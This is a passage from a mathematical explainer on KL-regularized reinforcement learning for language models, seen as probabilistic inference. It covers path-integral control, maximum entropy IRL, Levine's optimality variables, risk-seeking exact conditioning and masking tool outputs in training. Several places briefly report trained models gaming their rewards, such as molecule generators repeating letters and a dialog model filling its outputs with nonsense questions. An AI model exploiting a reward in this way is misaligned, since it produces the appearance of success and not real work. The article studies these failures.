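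Because the equation is linear, the control can be computed by simulation. A program simulates many paths without control and weights each by exp(−cost/λ). The best initial push is the weighted average of the random kicks at the start of each path. This estimate has the same weakness as estimating Z from the base model's samples. In one of Kappen's examples, a particle must pass through one of two gaps in a wall, and most uncontrolled paths hit the wall. Even with 100,000 uncontrolled paths, the error in the cost-to-go reached about 6. When Kappen guided the paths through the gaps and corrected their weights, 100 paths reduced the largest error to about 0.1.

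In another example, two narrow gaps lie at equal distances on either side of the center. While the wall is far off, the best control steers the particle toward the middle, and noise determines which side it ends up on. The control steers toward one gap only when the remaining time falls below 1/ν. Without noise, it steers toward one gap from the start. Robotics researchers took up the method from 2010, and *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) credits Theodorou and colleagues with much of its development in robot learning.

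### Maximum entropy as the uniform case

Another line of work reached the exponential form without a base model. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted to infer what drivers care about from the routes they take. Many distributions over routes match the observed averages, such as miles on highways or the number of left turns. They chose the one with the highest entropy (the most spread-out one), which makes the probability of a route proportional to exp(reward). Reward-model training similarly assumes that labelers choose a response with probability proportional to exp(reward).

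The data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks and covered more than 100,000 miles. On 7,403 trips held out from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, against 72.4% for the fastest route by expected travel time. The model's route matched at least 90% of the distance on 53.0% of trips, compared with 43.1% for the fastest route.

Entropy is H(π) = −Σ π(y) ln π(y), and its relation to the KL penalty takes one line. If there are N possible responses and the base model gives each of them probability 1/N, then

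KL(π‖π0) = ln N − H(π), so J(π) = E_π[r] + β H(π) − β ln N.

The last term is constant, so it does not affect the optimum. With a uniform base model, the KL penalty therefore acts as an entropy bonus, which gives the objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. For the 24-token GPT-2 continuations of Ziegler and colleagues, ln N would be about 260 nats. In the three-response example at β = 1, a uniform base model would give A, B and C probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The actual base model gives 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21, because its preference for A keeps C from dominating.

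"Uniform" has to mean uniform over whole responses, not over the choices at each step. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. Their model gives each route probability one third, whereas a model that chooses evenly at each junction gives one half to the separate route and one quarter to each of the others. The two kinds of uniformity agree for text of a fixed length, because every position has the same vocabulary.

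The conversion also works in the other direction, since minus the KL divergence is the average of ln π0(y) plus the entropy:

J(π) = E_π[ r(y) + β ln π0(y) ] + β H(π).

Any KL-regularized problem is a maximum-entropy problem with β log π0, the base model's scaled log-probability, added to the reward. The optimum depends only on the product π0 exp(r/β), so a uniform prior with likelihood π0 exp(r/β) gives the same optimum as the prior π0 with likelihood exp(r/β). The formula therefore does not determine which distribution is the prior, and π0 is the prior only because it existed before the reward was introduced.

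The 2008 model is exact when each action has a definite outcome. When outcomes are random, it is an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behavior. Ziebart and colleagues' *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (2009) extends the approach to random dynamics. Ziebart's 2010 doctoral thesis develops it into the principle of maximum causal entropy, in which each decision can depend only on what has already happened.

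### From control to sequence models

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied KL control to networks that generate sequences, citing Todorov and Kappen. The state is the sequence so far, the action is the next token, and a network already trained on data, which they call the prior policy, supplies the passive dynamics. Their objective, E[r]/c − KL, is J/β with β written as c. They note that earlier KL-control algorithms used a uniform prior or the policy's own previous version, and that the 2008 taxi model amounts to KL control with a uniform prior.

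The first application was generating melodies. The team trained a small network on 30,000 songs and then rewarded it for following rules of music theory, with c = 0.5. The original network put 63.3% of its notes in excessively repeated runs, and the tuned networks put almost none there because an excessive repeat reduced the reward by 100 units, so the tilt multiplied its probability by exp(−200). The share of notes belonging to a motif rose from 5.9% to about 75% in the two best versions, and listeners preferred the melodies from all three tuned versions to those from the original.

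Compliance with other rules fell. The share of melodies with a single highest note dropped from 64.7% to between 37% and 59%. Jaques and colleagues attribute this to the small reward of 3 for that rule, but their discounting probably contributed. They halved the value of future reward at every note and gave this reward only at the end of the melody, so it counted as only about 0.003 for a choice ten notes earlier. Because of the discount, even perfect training would not have produced the tilted optimum over whole melodies.

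The second application was chemical formulas written as text, where the share of valid molecules rose from 30.3% to 35.8%. The network learned shortcuts, such as repeating a single letter, until the team added penalties against them. The tuned network's molecules were also simpler, and their average drug-likeness score fell from 0.68 to 0.42.

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied KL control to conversation. They collected 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 chatbots. Most of the rewards were based on users' replies, including their positive sentiment, length and laughter, and another rewarded the chatbot for asking questions. Without the KL penalty, Q-learning learned to ask a question on every turn and to fill all 30 available tokens, often with nonsense. Human raters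 scored five qualities on seven-point scales, giving it a total of 11.9, against 14.0 to 14.7 for the three versions with KL control. KL control drew more positive reactions from users than the untuned chatbot that served as the prior, but its quality ratings were no better. The penalty prevented training from making the chatbot worse, but the rewards were too crude to improve it much.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty from these two papers to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with r given by their reward model and PPO in place of the Q-learning methods. In some experiments they raised β slightly whenever the KL divergence exceeded a target and lowered it when the divergence fell short. When summarizing, they fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. They had scaled the reward to a variance of 1 on the base model's output, so one standard deviation of reward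 offset 10 nats of KL divergence for the articles and 33 for the posts. Given two article summaries equally likely under the base model, the tilted optimum would produce the one whose reward was a standard deviation higher about 22,000 times as often.

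## Treating success as an observed event

In Todorov's duality, the estimator has a sensor that reads zero at every step, and nothing in the control problem corresponds to those readings. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, fills the gap by definition. At each step t, alongside the state s_t and the action a_t, Levine places a yes/no variable O_t, the optimality variable, and sets its probability of being 1 to

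p(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) = exp(r(s_t, a_t)).

Levine concedes that this may look arbitrary at first. The reason becomes clear only after conditioning on every O_t being 1 and asking which action sequences are then probable.

The setup is a graphical model, in which arrows show which variables each probability depends on. Arrows run from s_t and a_t to both the next state and O_t. This is the structure of a hidden Markov model, which has an unseen chain of states and one observation per step. Here O_t is the observation.

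Suppose each action has one definite result, and let π0(a_t | s_t) be the prior probability of an action. A trajectory τ, meaning a full sequence of states and actions, has a prior probability π0(τ) equal to the product of its action probabilities. Given the trajectory, the probability that every O_t equals 1 is exp(r₁) × exp(r₂) × …, which is the exponential of the total reward. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales:

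p(τ | every O_t = 1) = π0(τ) exp(Σ r(s_t, a_t)) / p(every O_t = 1).

Levine uses a uniform prior over actions, which loses no generality because the logarithm of any other prior can go into the reward.

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) applies this to text. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the prior is the base model. Appending a token is deterministic, whereas in a random environment conditioning would also change the environment's probabilities. Only a complete response has a reward, so the optimality variables at earlier tokens equal 1 with probability exp(0) = 1, and observing them adds no information. That leaves a single variable O with p(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y)/β), and the posterior given O = 1 is π*.

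### Rewards above zero

Response C in the running example has a reward of 2, so at β = 1 the definition would give O = 1 a probability of 7.39 and O = 0 a probability of −6.39. It therefore gives valid probabilities only if no reward exceeds zero.

One fix is to subtract the highest reward from every reward, which leaves the optimum unchanged. Subtracting 2 in the example makes it an ordinary application of Bayes' rule.

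| Response | Prior π0 | p(O = 1 given the response) | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.135 | 0.095 | 0.400 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.368 | 0.092 | 0.389 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.211 |

The products sum to 0.237, which is p(O = 1). A program could simulate this by rejection sampling, drawing a response from the base model and keeping it with the probability in the third column. It would keep about 24% of its draws, and those would follow π* exactly. Zhao and colleagues note that finding the maximum, which the repair requires, is equivalent to being able to sample this way, so the probabilistic reading does not make sampling any easier. Subtracting 3 instead of 2 would lower p(O = 1) to 0.087 and leave the posterior unchanged, so the probability of the "evidence" depends on an arbitrary choice.

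Levine's other repair drops the requirement that the factor be a probability. It treats exp(r) as a potential, a non-negative weight with no upper limit, attached to O = 1. The weight for O = 0 doesn't matter because nobody conditions on it. One can even delete O and attach the weight directly to the state and action, as Ziebart did in 2010. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026), a paper on exploration, calls the exponential form "harmless for the inference itself", although its own model uses a logistic function, whose values lie between 0 and 1.

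Subtracting the maximum also fails when there is no maximum. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) considers reward models that return a distribution over scores, and describes the likelihood reading as informal when that distribution is a Gaussian, which has no upper limit. The paper also shows that if O is taken literally when the score is uncertain, the probability of O = 1 is the average of exp(r/β) over the possible scores. If C's score were equally likely to be 1 or 3, then at β = 1 C would be treated as having a certain reward of 2.43, although its mean score is 2. Uncertainty therefore raises the reward a response is credited with, which is a problem because training tends to exploit a reward model's errors. Hahami and colleagues recommend the opposite correction, derived from a worst-case argument, under which C would count as 1.57.

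### Why the exponential

Earlier work made the probability of the event proportional to the reward itself. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) mapped Hinton's relative payoff procedure, a learning rule from 1989, to expectation-maximization, a standard algorithm for fitting models with hidden variables. They used the mapping to prove that, under certain conditions, the rule raises the average reward even when it changes the parameters by large amounts.

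*Robot Trajectory Optimization using Approximate Inference* (Toussaint, 2009) replaced the proportional form with exp(−cost). The log-probability of success along a trajectory is then the negative of its total cost, so the trajectory that makes success most probable has the lowest total cost. Toussaint used this to plan reaching movements for a simulated humanoid robot. With its best settings, the planner reached the same cost as a standard method in about half the time.

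The exponential has another advantage when rewards are learned from human comparisons. In the example, making the probability of success proportional to reward gives A, B and C posterior probabilities of 0, 0.71 and 0.29. Adding 1 to every reward changes these to 0.52, 0.37 and 0.11, so the posterior depends on a constant that the comparisons cannot determine. Among continuous positive functions of the reward, only exponentials give a posterior that stays the same when a constant is added to every reward.

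### Backward messages

We can compute p(O = 1) one token at a time, from the end of the response to its beginning. The backward message at a partial response is the probability that O will equal 1 if the base model writes the rest. For a complete response, it is exp(r/β). For a partial one, it is the average of the messages one token later, weighted by the base model's next-token probabilities.

Suppose B and C both begin with "Yes" and A begins with "No". The base model writes "Yes" 30% of the time, and then completes it as B with probability 5/6 and as C with probability 1/6. With the shifted rewards, the message after "Yes" is 5/6 × 0.368 + 1/6 × 1 = 0.473, and the message after "No" is 0.135. At the empty response, the message is 0.3 × 0.473 + 0.7 × 0.135 = 0.237, which matches the earlier value of p(O = 1). This recursion is Todorov's linear equation for z.

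Levine calls the logarithm of the messages V because it behaves like the value function of reinforcement learning, the counterpart of the cost-to-go. Multiplying V by β and adding back the subtracted maximum gives the soft value. After "Yes", the soft value is 1.25, which lies between the base model's average reward from that point, 1.17, and the best available reward, 2. At β = 0.1 it would be 1.82, and it approaches 2 as β shrinks further.

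Computing a message exactly requires summing over every possible continuation, which is impossible for long text. Zhao and colleagues train a network to approximate the messages, which they call twist functions. Their sampler writes many partial responses in parallel, periodically duplicating those with promising messages and dropping others.

### The evidence lower bound

Variational inference approximates a posterior by maximizing a lower bound on the log-probability of the observation. Here the observation is O = 1. Let π be any policy, and let r be the reward after the shift. Multiplying and dividing by π(y) gives

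ln p(O = 1) = ln Σ π(y) · [ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) ].

The right side is the logarithm of an average over π. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

ln p(O = 1) ≥ Σ π(y) ln[ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) ] = E_π[r]/β − KL(π‖π0).

The right side is the evidence lower bound (ELBO) and equals J(π)/β, so maximizing reward minus the KL penalty is the same as maximizing the ELBO. The shift only subtracts a constant from both.

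Bayes' rule also gives the size of the gap. The numerator inside the brackets, π0(y) exp(r(y)/β), equals p(O = 1) π*(y), so the ELBO equals ln p(O = 1) − KL(π‖π*). The gap is therefore KL(π‖π*), and multiplying it by β gives the shortfall of π in the earlier derivation. For the base model in the example, the ELBO is 0.35 − 2 = −1.65 and ln p(O = 1) is ln 0.237 = −1.441. The gap of 0.209 matches the base model's shortfall. Jensen's inequality becomes an equality only when the bracketed ratio is the same for every response, that is, when every response has the same modified reward.

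Levine derives the bound for whole trajectories and lets the approximating distribution change the actions but not the environment's dynamics. When the dynamics are deterministic, the best π still reproduces the posterior exactly. Toussaint's earlier bound averages over the prior itself, which corresponds to setting π = π0, so it contains only the expected cost and no KL term. Toussaint concluded that maximizing the probability of success does not in general minimize the expected cost.

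Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012), in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, connected control as inference to ordinary control, which has no KL penalty. They proved that if the search covers only deterministic policies and the prior is uniform, minimizing the KL divergence to the unnormalized posterior is equivalent to minimizing expected cost. They also repeated the minimization without the restriction to deterministic policies, using each solution as the next prior. The expected cost never rises between rounds and converges to the lowest achievable value. In the three-response example, each round multiplies in another factor of exp(r/β), so n rounds have the same effect as dividing β by n. After five rounds at β = 1, C has a probability of 97%.

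Some recent algorithms also use a moving prior. For example, *Posterior Optimization with Clipped Objective for Bridging Efficiency and Stability* (2026) derives the same bound with the current policy as the prior, so the KL penalty limits how far each update moves the policy instead of keeping the final policy close to a fixed starting policy.

### Soft and hard conditioning

The likelihood of success can be limited to 0 and 1. Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, treated actions as hidden variables with a prior and planned by computing their posterior given that the agent reaches its goal within a set number of steps. If each action sequence either always or never reaches the goal, the failing sequences have likelihood 0 and therefore posterior probability 0. Conditioning a language model on a correct answer likewise removes the wrong responses and rescales the probabilities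 of the rest.

An exponential weight is milder. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and the base model is correct with probability p. The tilt multiplies the odds of a correct response by exp(1/β), and *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026) gives the resulting success probability as

p exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p exp(1/β)).

With p = 0.2, the probability of a correct response is 65% at β = 0.5 and 99.98% at β = 0.1, and it stays below 100% for any positive β. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) proves that such a tilt leaves the relative probabilities among the correct responses unchanged, and likewise among the wrong ones. The tilted optimum is therefore a mixture of the same two distributions as the base model, with more weight on the correct responses, whereas hard conditioning puts all the weight on them.

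| Model (p = 0.2, β = 0.5) | Success rate | KL from π0 | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 0 | 0.200 |
| Tilted optimum | 65% | 0.47 | 0.412 |
| Conditioned on a correct answer | 100% | 1.61 | 0.195 |

At this β, the conditioned model scores slightly below the base model, because the last 35 percentage points of success increase the KL penalty by more than they increase the reward. It becomes the optimum only in the limit β → 0, or if a wrong answer has a reward of minus infinity. It is still the policy closest to the base model in KL divergence among those that never fail.

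In hard conditioning, the likelihood can be the actual frequency of a recorded event. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studies the common practice of training a model to imitate its own successful attempts. In one example, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the starting policy picks each half the time. Conditioning on success moves the policy to 49.5% and 50.5%, which raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%, or 1% of the available gain. The exponential tilt has an adjustable coefficient β, which conditioning on success lacks. With the success rate as the reward, the tilt gives almost the same policy at β = 0.5 and picks the better option 73% of the time at β = 0.01.

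Russo proves that conditioning on success maximizes a first-order estimate of the success rate subject to a limit on the χ² divergence, rather than solving the KL-regularized problem. The χ² divergence is the average squared relative change in probability under the starting policy, and the variation in success rates among the available actions determines its limit. It penalizes large increases in rare actions much more heavily than the KL divergence does, so Russo describes the method as conservative. Exact conditioning never lowers the success rate, and where it fails to help, it barely changes the policy.

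Conditioning on graded rewards requires a threshold. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) offers both an exponential weight and a threshold for finding a model's low-reward responses. In the three-response example, keeping only responses with a reward of at least 1 removes A and leaves B at 83% and C at 17%. This is the same five-to-one ratio as in the base model, although C has the higher reward. The exponential weight at β = 1 keeps A as the most common response but gives C more probability, 21%. Russo finds that thresholds can increase the improvement from conditioning, at the risk of optimizing something other than the original reward.

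## Over-optimism when the environment is random

Levine's graphical model gives an exact answer when each action has one definite result. When results are partly random, conditioning on success changes the probabilities of those results as well as the choice of action. Suppose someone hears that a friend left a casino richer. The news makes it more likely that the friend placed a large bet and that the bet won. The odds on the next spin haven't changed, so it would be a mistake to copy the bet expecting to win.

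The prior probability of a trajectory includes the environment's transition probabilities, so Bayesian conditioning reweights chance events as well as choices. *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) writes out the resulting posterior and notes that the policy obtained from it is "optimal" only because of the conditioning, since no cost that it minimizes has been specified.

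### A safe act and a gamble

Suppose an agent can choose a safe act with reward −1 or a risky act whose reward is 0 or −10 with equal probability. The prior gives each act probability 0.5, and β is 1. No reward exceeds zero, so exp(r) can be the probability of the event O = 1.

The safe act makes O = 1 with probability exp(−1) ≈ 0.368. The risky act does so with probability 0.500, the average of exp(0) and exp(−10). By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of the risky act is 0.500/(0.500 + 0.368) ≈ 0.576. Given the risky act and O = 1, the posterior probability that the coin landed well is 0.99995, although the coin is fair.

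We can instead average the rewards before taking the exponential. The risky act has an average reward of −5, so its factor is exp(−5), or 0.0067, and its probability falls to 0.018.

| Policy | Probability of the risky act | Average reward | Chance of losing 10 | J at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.500 | −3.00 | 25% | −3.00 |
| Exact conditioning | 0.576 | −3.30 | 29% | −3.32 |
| Rewards averaged first | 0.018 | −1.07 | 0.9% | −1.68 |

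Exact conditioning scores lower than the prior, and a smaller β lowers its score further. At β = 0.1, it picks the risky act 99.99% of the time, while averaging first almost never does. Exact conditioning favors the safe act only when β is above about 1.44.

### Two backups

Levine traces the difference to a single line in the recursion for the backward messages. A backup is the rule that computes the value of an action from the values of the states it can lead to. With β written in, the exact model has the backup

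Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β ln E[ exp(V(s′)/β) ],

where s′ is the next state, V is its soft value and E is the average over the environment's randomness. The alternative is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ V(s′) ].

In the gamble, the risky act has value −0.693 under the exact backup, higher than −1, and value −5 under the other backup. The exponential is so steep that one very good outcome can dominate the average, even when other outcomes are likely and terrible. Levine calls this behavior risk-seeking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the optimism "an artifact of exact inference in the model, not a feature". *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (2021) finds the same tendency in its planning algorithm. The tendency strengthens as the plan improves, because the algorithm sharpens its likelihood as the average cost falls.

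The Gibbs variational principle shows what the exact backup assumes. Applied to the environment's probabilities p instead of the base model, it reads

β ln E_p[ exp(V/β) ] = max over q of { E_q[V] − β KL(q‖p) }.

The right side is the value an agent could achieve if it could change the environment's probabilities at will, with a penalty of β per nat of KL divergence from the true ones. Making a fair coin always land well incurs a penalty of ln 2, or 0.693, so the risky act has a value of −0.693. Levine likewise interprets the problem as an assumption that the agent has some control over the dynamics and is penalized for changing them. That assumption is true in Todorov's linearly solvable problems, where the controller chooses the transition probabilities and incurs the KL penalty, but false for a coin that nobody can influence.

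### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's repair keeps the graphical model and restricts the approximation to it. The approximating distribution over trajectories must use the environment's true probabilities, for the starting state as well as for every transition, and only the policy π may vary. In the evidence lower bound, the transition probabilities then appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel, leaving

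ln p(O = 1) ≥ E_π[ Σ r(s, a)/β − Σ ln( π(a|s)/π0(a|s) ) ],

with the sums running over the steps of the trajectory. Multiplied by β, the right side is the expected total reward minus β times a KL penalty on the actions alone. Solving it from the last step backward gives the E[V] backup, and at each state the best policy is π0(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β), renormalized. Every individual choice is still an exponential tilt of the prior. Statisticians call this structured variational inference, because the approximating family has a structure imposed on it in advance.

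Under this restriction, the best value of the bound in the gamble is −1.675, while ln p(O = 1) is −0.835. The gap of 0.840 is the KL divergence from the best permitted distribution over acts and coin flips to the exact posterior. No policy can close the gap, because the coin nearly always lands in the bettor's favor under the posterior, and a policy can't change the coin's odds.

The lower bound is a better objective than the quantity it bounds. A policy that maximized p(O = 1) would always choose the risky act, since 0.500 is more than 0.368. The bound takes the logarithm before it averages over the coin, which undoes the exponential and leaves the average reward.

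Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) go further in *What type of inference is planning?* and argue that planning is a distinct type of inference. They look for the policy that maximizes (1/λ) ln E[exp(λ × total reward)], where λ is a risk parameter corresponding to 1/β. Only the policy can change, but the objective still averages over chance after exponentiating the reward, so the risky act wins in the gamble whenever λ is above about 0.69. As λ approaches zero, the objective becomes the ordinary expected reward. They prove that this problem has a variational form whose entropy term includes the randomness of the next states but not of the actions. The established types of inference weight the entropy terms differently, and they find from their analysis that these are adequate for planning only when the environment has little randomness. Their experiments on synthetic problems and International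 Planning Competition tasks support this.

Levine admits that fixing the dynamics is a somewhat unsatisfying departure from the plain graphical model, then presents it as variational inference. Either way, the policy we want in a random environment is not the posterior distribution of actions given O = 1. We could make the two match by redefining the event so that p(O = 1 | a) is exp((average reward of a)/β), but computing that likelihood already requires averaging over chance, which is the hard part of planning.

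### Learning from successful attempts

Russo's theorem that conditioning on success never lowers the success rate also holds in random environments. The gamble is consistent with it because success there means O = 1. Exact conditioning raises the probability of O = 1 from 43.4% under the prior to 44.4%, while the average reward falls from −3.00 to −3.30. The two can move in opposite directions because the exponential makes the success rate a risk-seeking measure of reward.

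Russo avoids this by converting rewards to successes differently. He rescales the reward to lie between 0 and 1 and counts each attempt as a success with probability equal to the rescaled reward. In the gamble, the safe act then succeeds 90% of the time and the risky act 50%. Conditioning on success lowers the risky act's probability from 0.5 to 0.357 and raises the average reward to −2.43. The improvement is much smaller than under the policy that takes the risky act with probability 0.018.

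The success rate rises from 70% to 75.7%, a relative gain of 8.2%. Russo proves that the relative gain from following the conditioned policy at any one state equals both the χ² divergence between the new and old policies there and the squared coefficient of variation of the actions' success rates (their variance divided by their squared mean). All three are 0.082 here. A developer can therefore estimate the local gain from the divergence between the two policies, without collecting or scoring any new attempts.

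Defining success by a reward threshold can make the policy over-optimistic again. If only a reward above −1 counted as success, only the risky act could succeed, so the conditioned policy would always choose it and get an average reward of −5. Russo illustrates the trade-off with 100 options. Ninety-nine have an average reward of 0.5, with outcomes concentrated near 0 and 1, and one reliably gives about 0.9. Moderately high thresholds pick out the reliable option much better than the faithful labels do. At the highest thresholds, the method selects volatile options that occasionally score close to 1 and performs worse than the starting policy.

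A policy trained to imitate successful attempts copies their actions but, in Russo's phrase, "cannot re-create the luck". In the gamble, only about one success in 38,000 contains a lost bet, whereas the policy given by exact conditioning loses a bet in 29% of its runs. A model trained on the successes would therefore see almost no examples of how to continue after a loss. Russo's bound on the damage from imperfect imitation includes a factor for this mismatch between the training attempts and actual runs. The factor is 1 when each action has only one possible result, as when a model only generates text.

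### Prompts as the first random event

When a language model answers a fixed prompt without using tools, the environment adds no randomness. All the randomness comes from sampling the policy, which training can change. Exact conditioning and inference with the dynamics held fixed therefore give the same answer, and π* is the exact posterior.

The prompt is also random, though, because nobody training the model controls what users ask. Levine's exact posterior conditions the starting state too, which here is the prompt, so across a collection of prompts it would multiply each prompt's probability by its partition function Z. Suppose a training set contains two prompts in equal numbers, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.5. If the base model answers the easy prompt correctly 90% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time, their partition functions are 6.75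 and 1.64. After normalization, joint conditioning would raise the easy prompt's share from 50% to 80%.

This reweighting would not be well defined for a learned reward model, whose zero is arbitrary. Adding 1 to both rewards on the hard prompt does not change any comparison between responses or any optimal response, but it raises that prompt's Z to 12.1 and its share from 20% to 64%. The usual objective avoids the problem by drawing prompts from a fixed distribution and penalizing divergence separately for each prompt. Its best value is the average of β ln Z over prompts instead of β times the logarithm of the average Z, which is the same difference as between the two backups.

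A developer can bring the bias back by sampling the two prompts equally often and pooling only the correct answers, since the training set would then have nine easy examples for every hard one. The ideal response to each prompt would stay the same, but a network of limited capacity would be trained mostly on the prompt it could already answer.

### Tool results and user turns

Models that search the web, run code or converse over several turns face a random environment. A transcript alternates between text the model wrote and text from elsewhere, such as search results or a user's reply. Its probability is the product of the model's probabilities for its own tokens and the environment's probabilities for the rest. The environment's factors are the same for the trained model and the base model, so they cancel in the ratio of the two models' transcript probabilities. The KL divergence between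 whole transcripts therefore equals the expected sum of the penalties on the model's own tokens. If developers apply the penalty only to those tokens and average the reward over real tool results, they are solving the fixed-dynamics problem.

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) work out the optimum for this case in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*. They start from the final turn, where the answer is the familiar tilt, and go backward. The value of an earlier action is the plain average of the soft values that follow the possible tool results, and the policy at that turn is the base model tilted by exp(value/β). (The same kind of recursion runs over the individual tokens within each turn.)

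They then ask whether direct preference optimization still reaches this optimum when it compares whole transcripts. Their derivation leaves an extra term that measures luck, which is the sum over turns of the difference between the soft value that actually followed and the average soft value expected beforehand. The term is zero, and the method exact, when the tool's output depends only on what the model wrote, as when the tool executes a mathematical program. When a person or another language model supplies the replies, the term is not zero and the method is biased.

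In the gamble, a labeler comparing a risky transcript with a safe one would prefer the risky one 73% of the time if the coin landed well and almost never if it landed badly, so 36.6% of the time overall. Fitting the policy to those choices gives the risky act a probability of 0.366, twenty times the correct 0.018. Xiong and colleagues suggest learning the soft values separately and using them to correct for luck, but leave this to future work. They tested their method, without this correction, only on mathematics with a code interpreter, where one 7-billion-parameter model improved from 77.5% to 83.9% on a set of grade-school problems.

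Developers arrived at the same rule about tokens mostly for practical reasons. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), whose *Search-R1* trains a model to query a search engine while reasoning, exclude the retrieved passages from the training update and the KL term, which they say stabilizes training. *VAGEN* (2025), a method for agents that work from images, adds the KL penalty to the reward signal token by token within each of the agent's actions. By 2026 the rule was standard. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) states that the mathematics requires it, because the policy did not generate the observations. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) builds it in by defining a transcript's probability as a product over action tokens only.

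The mistake is easy to make because a language model assigns a probability to every token in its context, whoever wrote it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that without a mask to exclude outside text, training treats search results as the model's own decisions. The optimism of exact conditioning suggests a more specific harm, which is that the update would raise the probability of whatever tool results appeared in high-reward transcripts. In the gamble, the model would learn to predict that the coin lands well even though the coin is still fair.

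When the environment is a simulated user, keeping it fixed is a choice, because developers could train the simulator too. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains an agent in conversation with a learned user model, keeps that model frozen, and leaves the user's words out of the update. If the developers had trained both to earn the same reward, the simulated users could have become easier to please, and the agent would have learned to serve users unlike real ones.

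*Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026), a theoretical study of vision-language models, removes the randomness by assuming that each tool's output is a deterministic function of the call. There are then no lucky outcomes to condition on, so the exact posterior is achievable again. The assumption suits a calculator better than a live website or a person. It also leaves aside the case where a tool behaves consistently but nobody knows in advance how, which raises a separate difficulty for the likelihood interpretation.

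Masking does not remove luck from the reward. A single score at the end of a long transcript often applies equally to every action in it, including a poor search query that happened to return the right page. The luck averages out over many runs, because standard policy-gradient training estimates the expected reward and never exponentiates a single outcome. With few runs it can mislead, since two risky attempts in the gamble both succeed a quarter of the time. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* describes several remedies that score individual turns, including one that trains a separate evaluator on information the agent lacks. Xiong and colleagues point to a simpler remedy, continuing many times from the same place in a transcript and averaging the results.

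### Optimism from an uncertain reward

A self-contained answer can still have a random reward, as in the earlier case where C's score was equally likely to be 1 or 3 and counted as 2.43. Hahami and colleagues, writing in June 2026, give the general formula for this effective reward,

r_eff(y) = β ln E[ exp(r(y)/β) ].

This effective reward is the exact backup with the reward in place of the next state's value, and it is never below the mean reward. For a Gaussian reward with mean μ and variance σ², it equals μ + σ²/(2β). If response C in the running example had a mean reward of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, its effective reward would be 2.5 at β = 1 and 7 at β = 0.1. Reducing the KL coefficient β therefore increases the bonus for uncertainty and also weakens the restraint on the policy.

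If the score is treated like the coin, as chance that the policy can't influence, its value is the mean. Hahami and colleagues prefer a value below the mean, −β ln E[exp(−r/β)], which for a Gaussian is μ − σ²/(2β). It comes from imagining an adversary who can change the distribution of scores to lower their expected value, with a penalty of β per nat of KL divergence. The exact backup corresponds to the same setup with a helper who tries to raise the expected score instead. The reason to go below the mean is that reward errors, unlike coin flips, don't cancel across runs. A reward model that overrates a type of response overrates it every time, and training makes those responses more common.

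Two existing ways of combining several reward models are limits of the pessimistic formula, which approaches the average of their scores as β becomes very large and the lowest score as β approaches zero. A third rule, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, matches the formula when the scores are Gaussian but can be very inaccurate otherwise. If C's score is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the exact pessimistic value at β = 0.1 is 1.07, while the variance rule gives −3, lower than either score. Hahami and colleagues show the same failure in an example with ten reward models. They still recommend the variance rule by default, because developers seldom have more than ten models and cannot estimate the finer shape of the distribution from so few. With five, even the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%. They derive these results mathematically and do not train a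 model with any of the rules.

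## How the optimum splits into next-token probabilities

A language model that answers without tools chooses every token after the prompt, so in principle it can match π* exactly. But π* assigns probabilities to whole responses, and the model writes one token at a time. It needs next-token probabilities, and it can't apply the factor exp(r/β) directly to each token because the reward is defined only for complete responses.

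The soft value takes the place of the missing reward. For a partial response s, let the base model finish the response many times, and average exp(r/β) over the results:

V(s) = β ln E_π0[ exp(r(y)/β) | y begins with s ].

If t is a possible next token and st is the partial response with t added, the optimal rule is

π*(t | s) = π0(t | s) exp( (V(st) − V(s)) / β ).

A token gains probability if it raises the soft value V and loses probability if it lowers V. For a complete response, V equals the reward, and for the empty response, V equals β ln Z.

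### Summing over continuations

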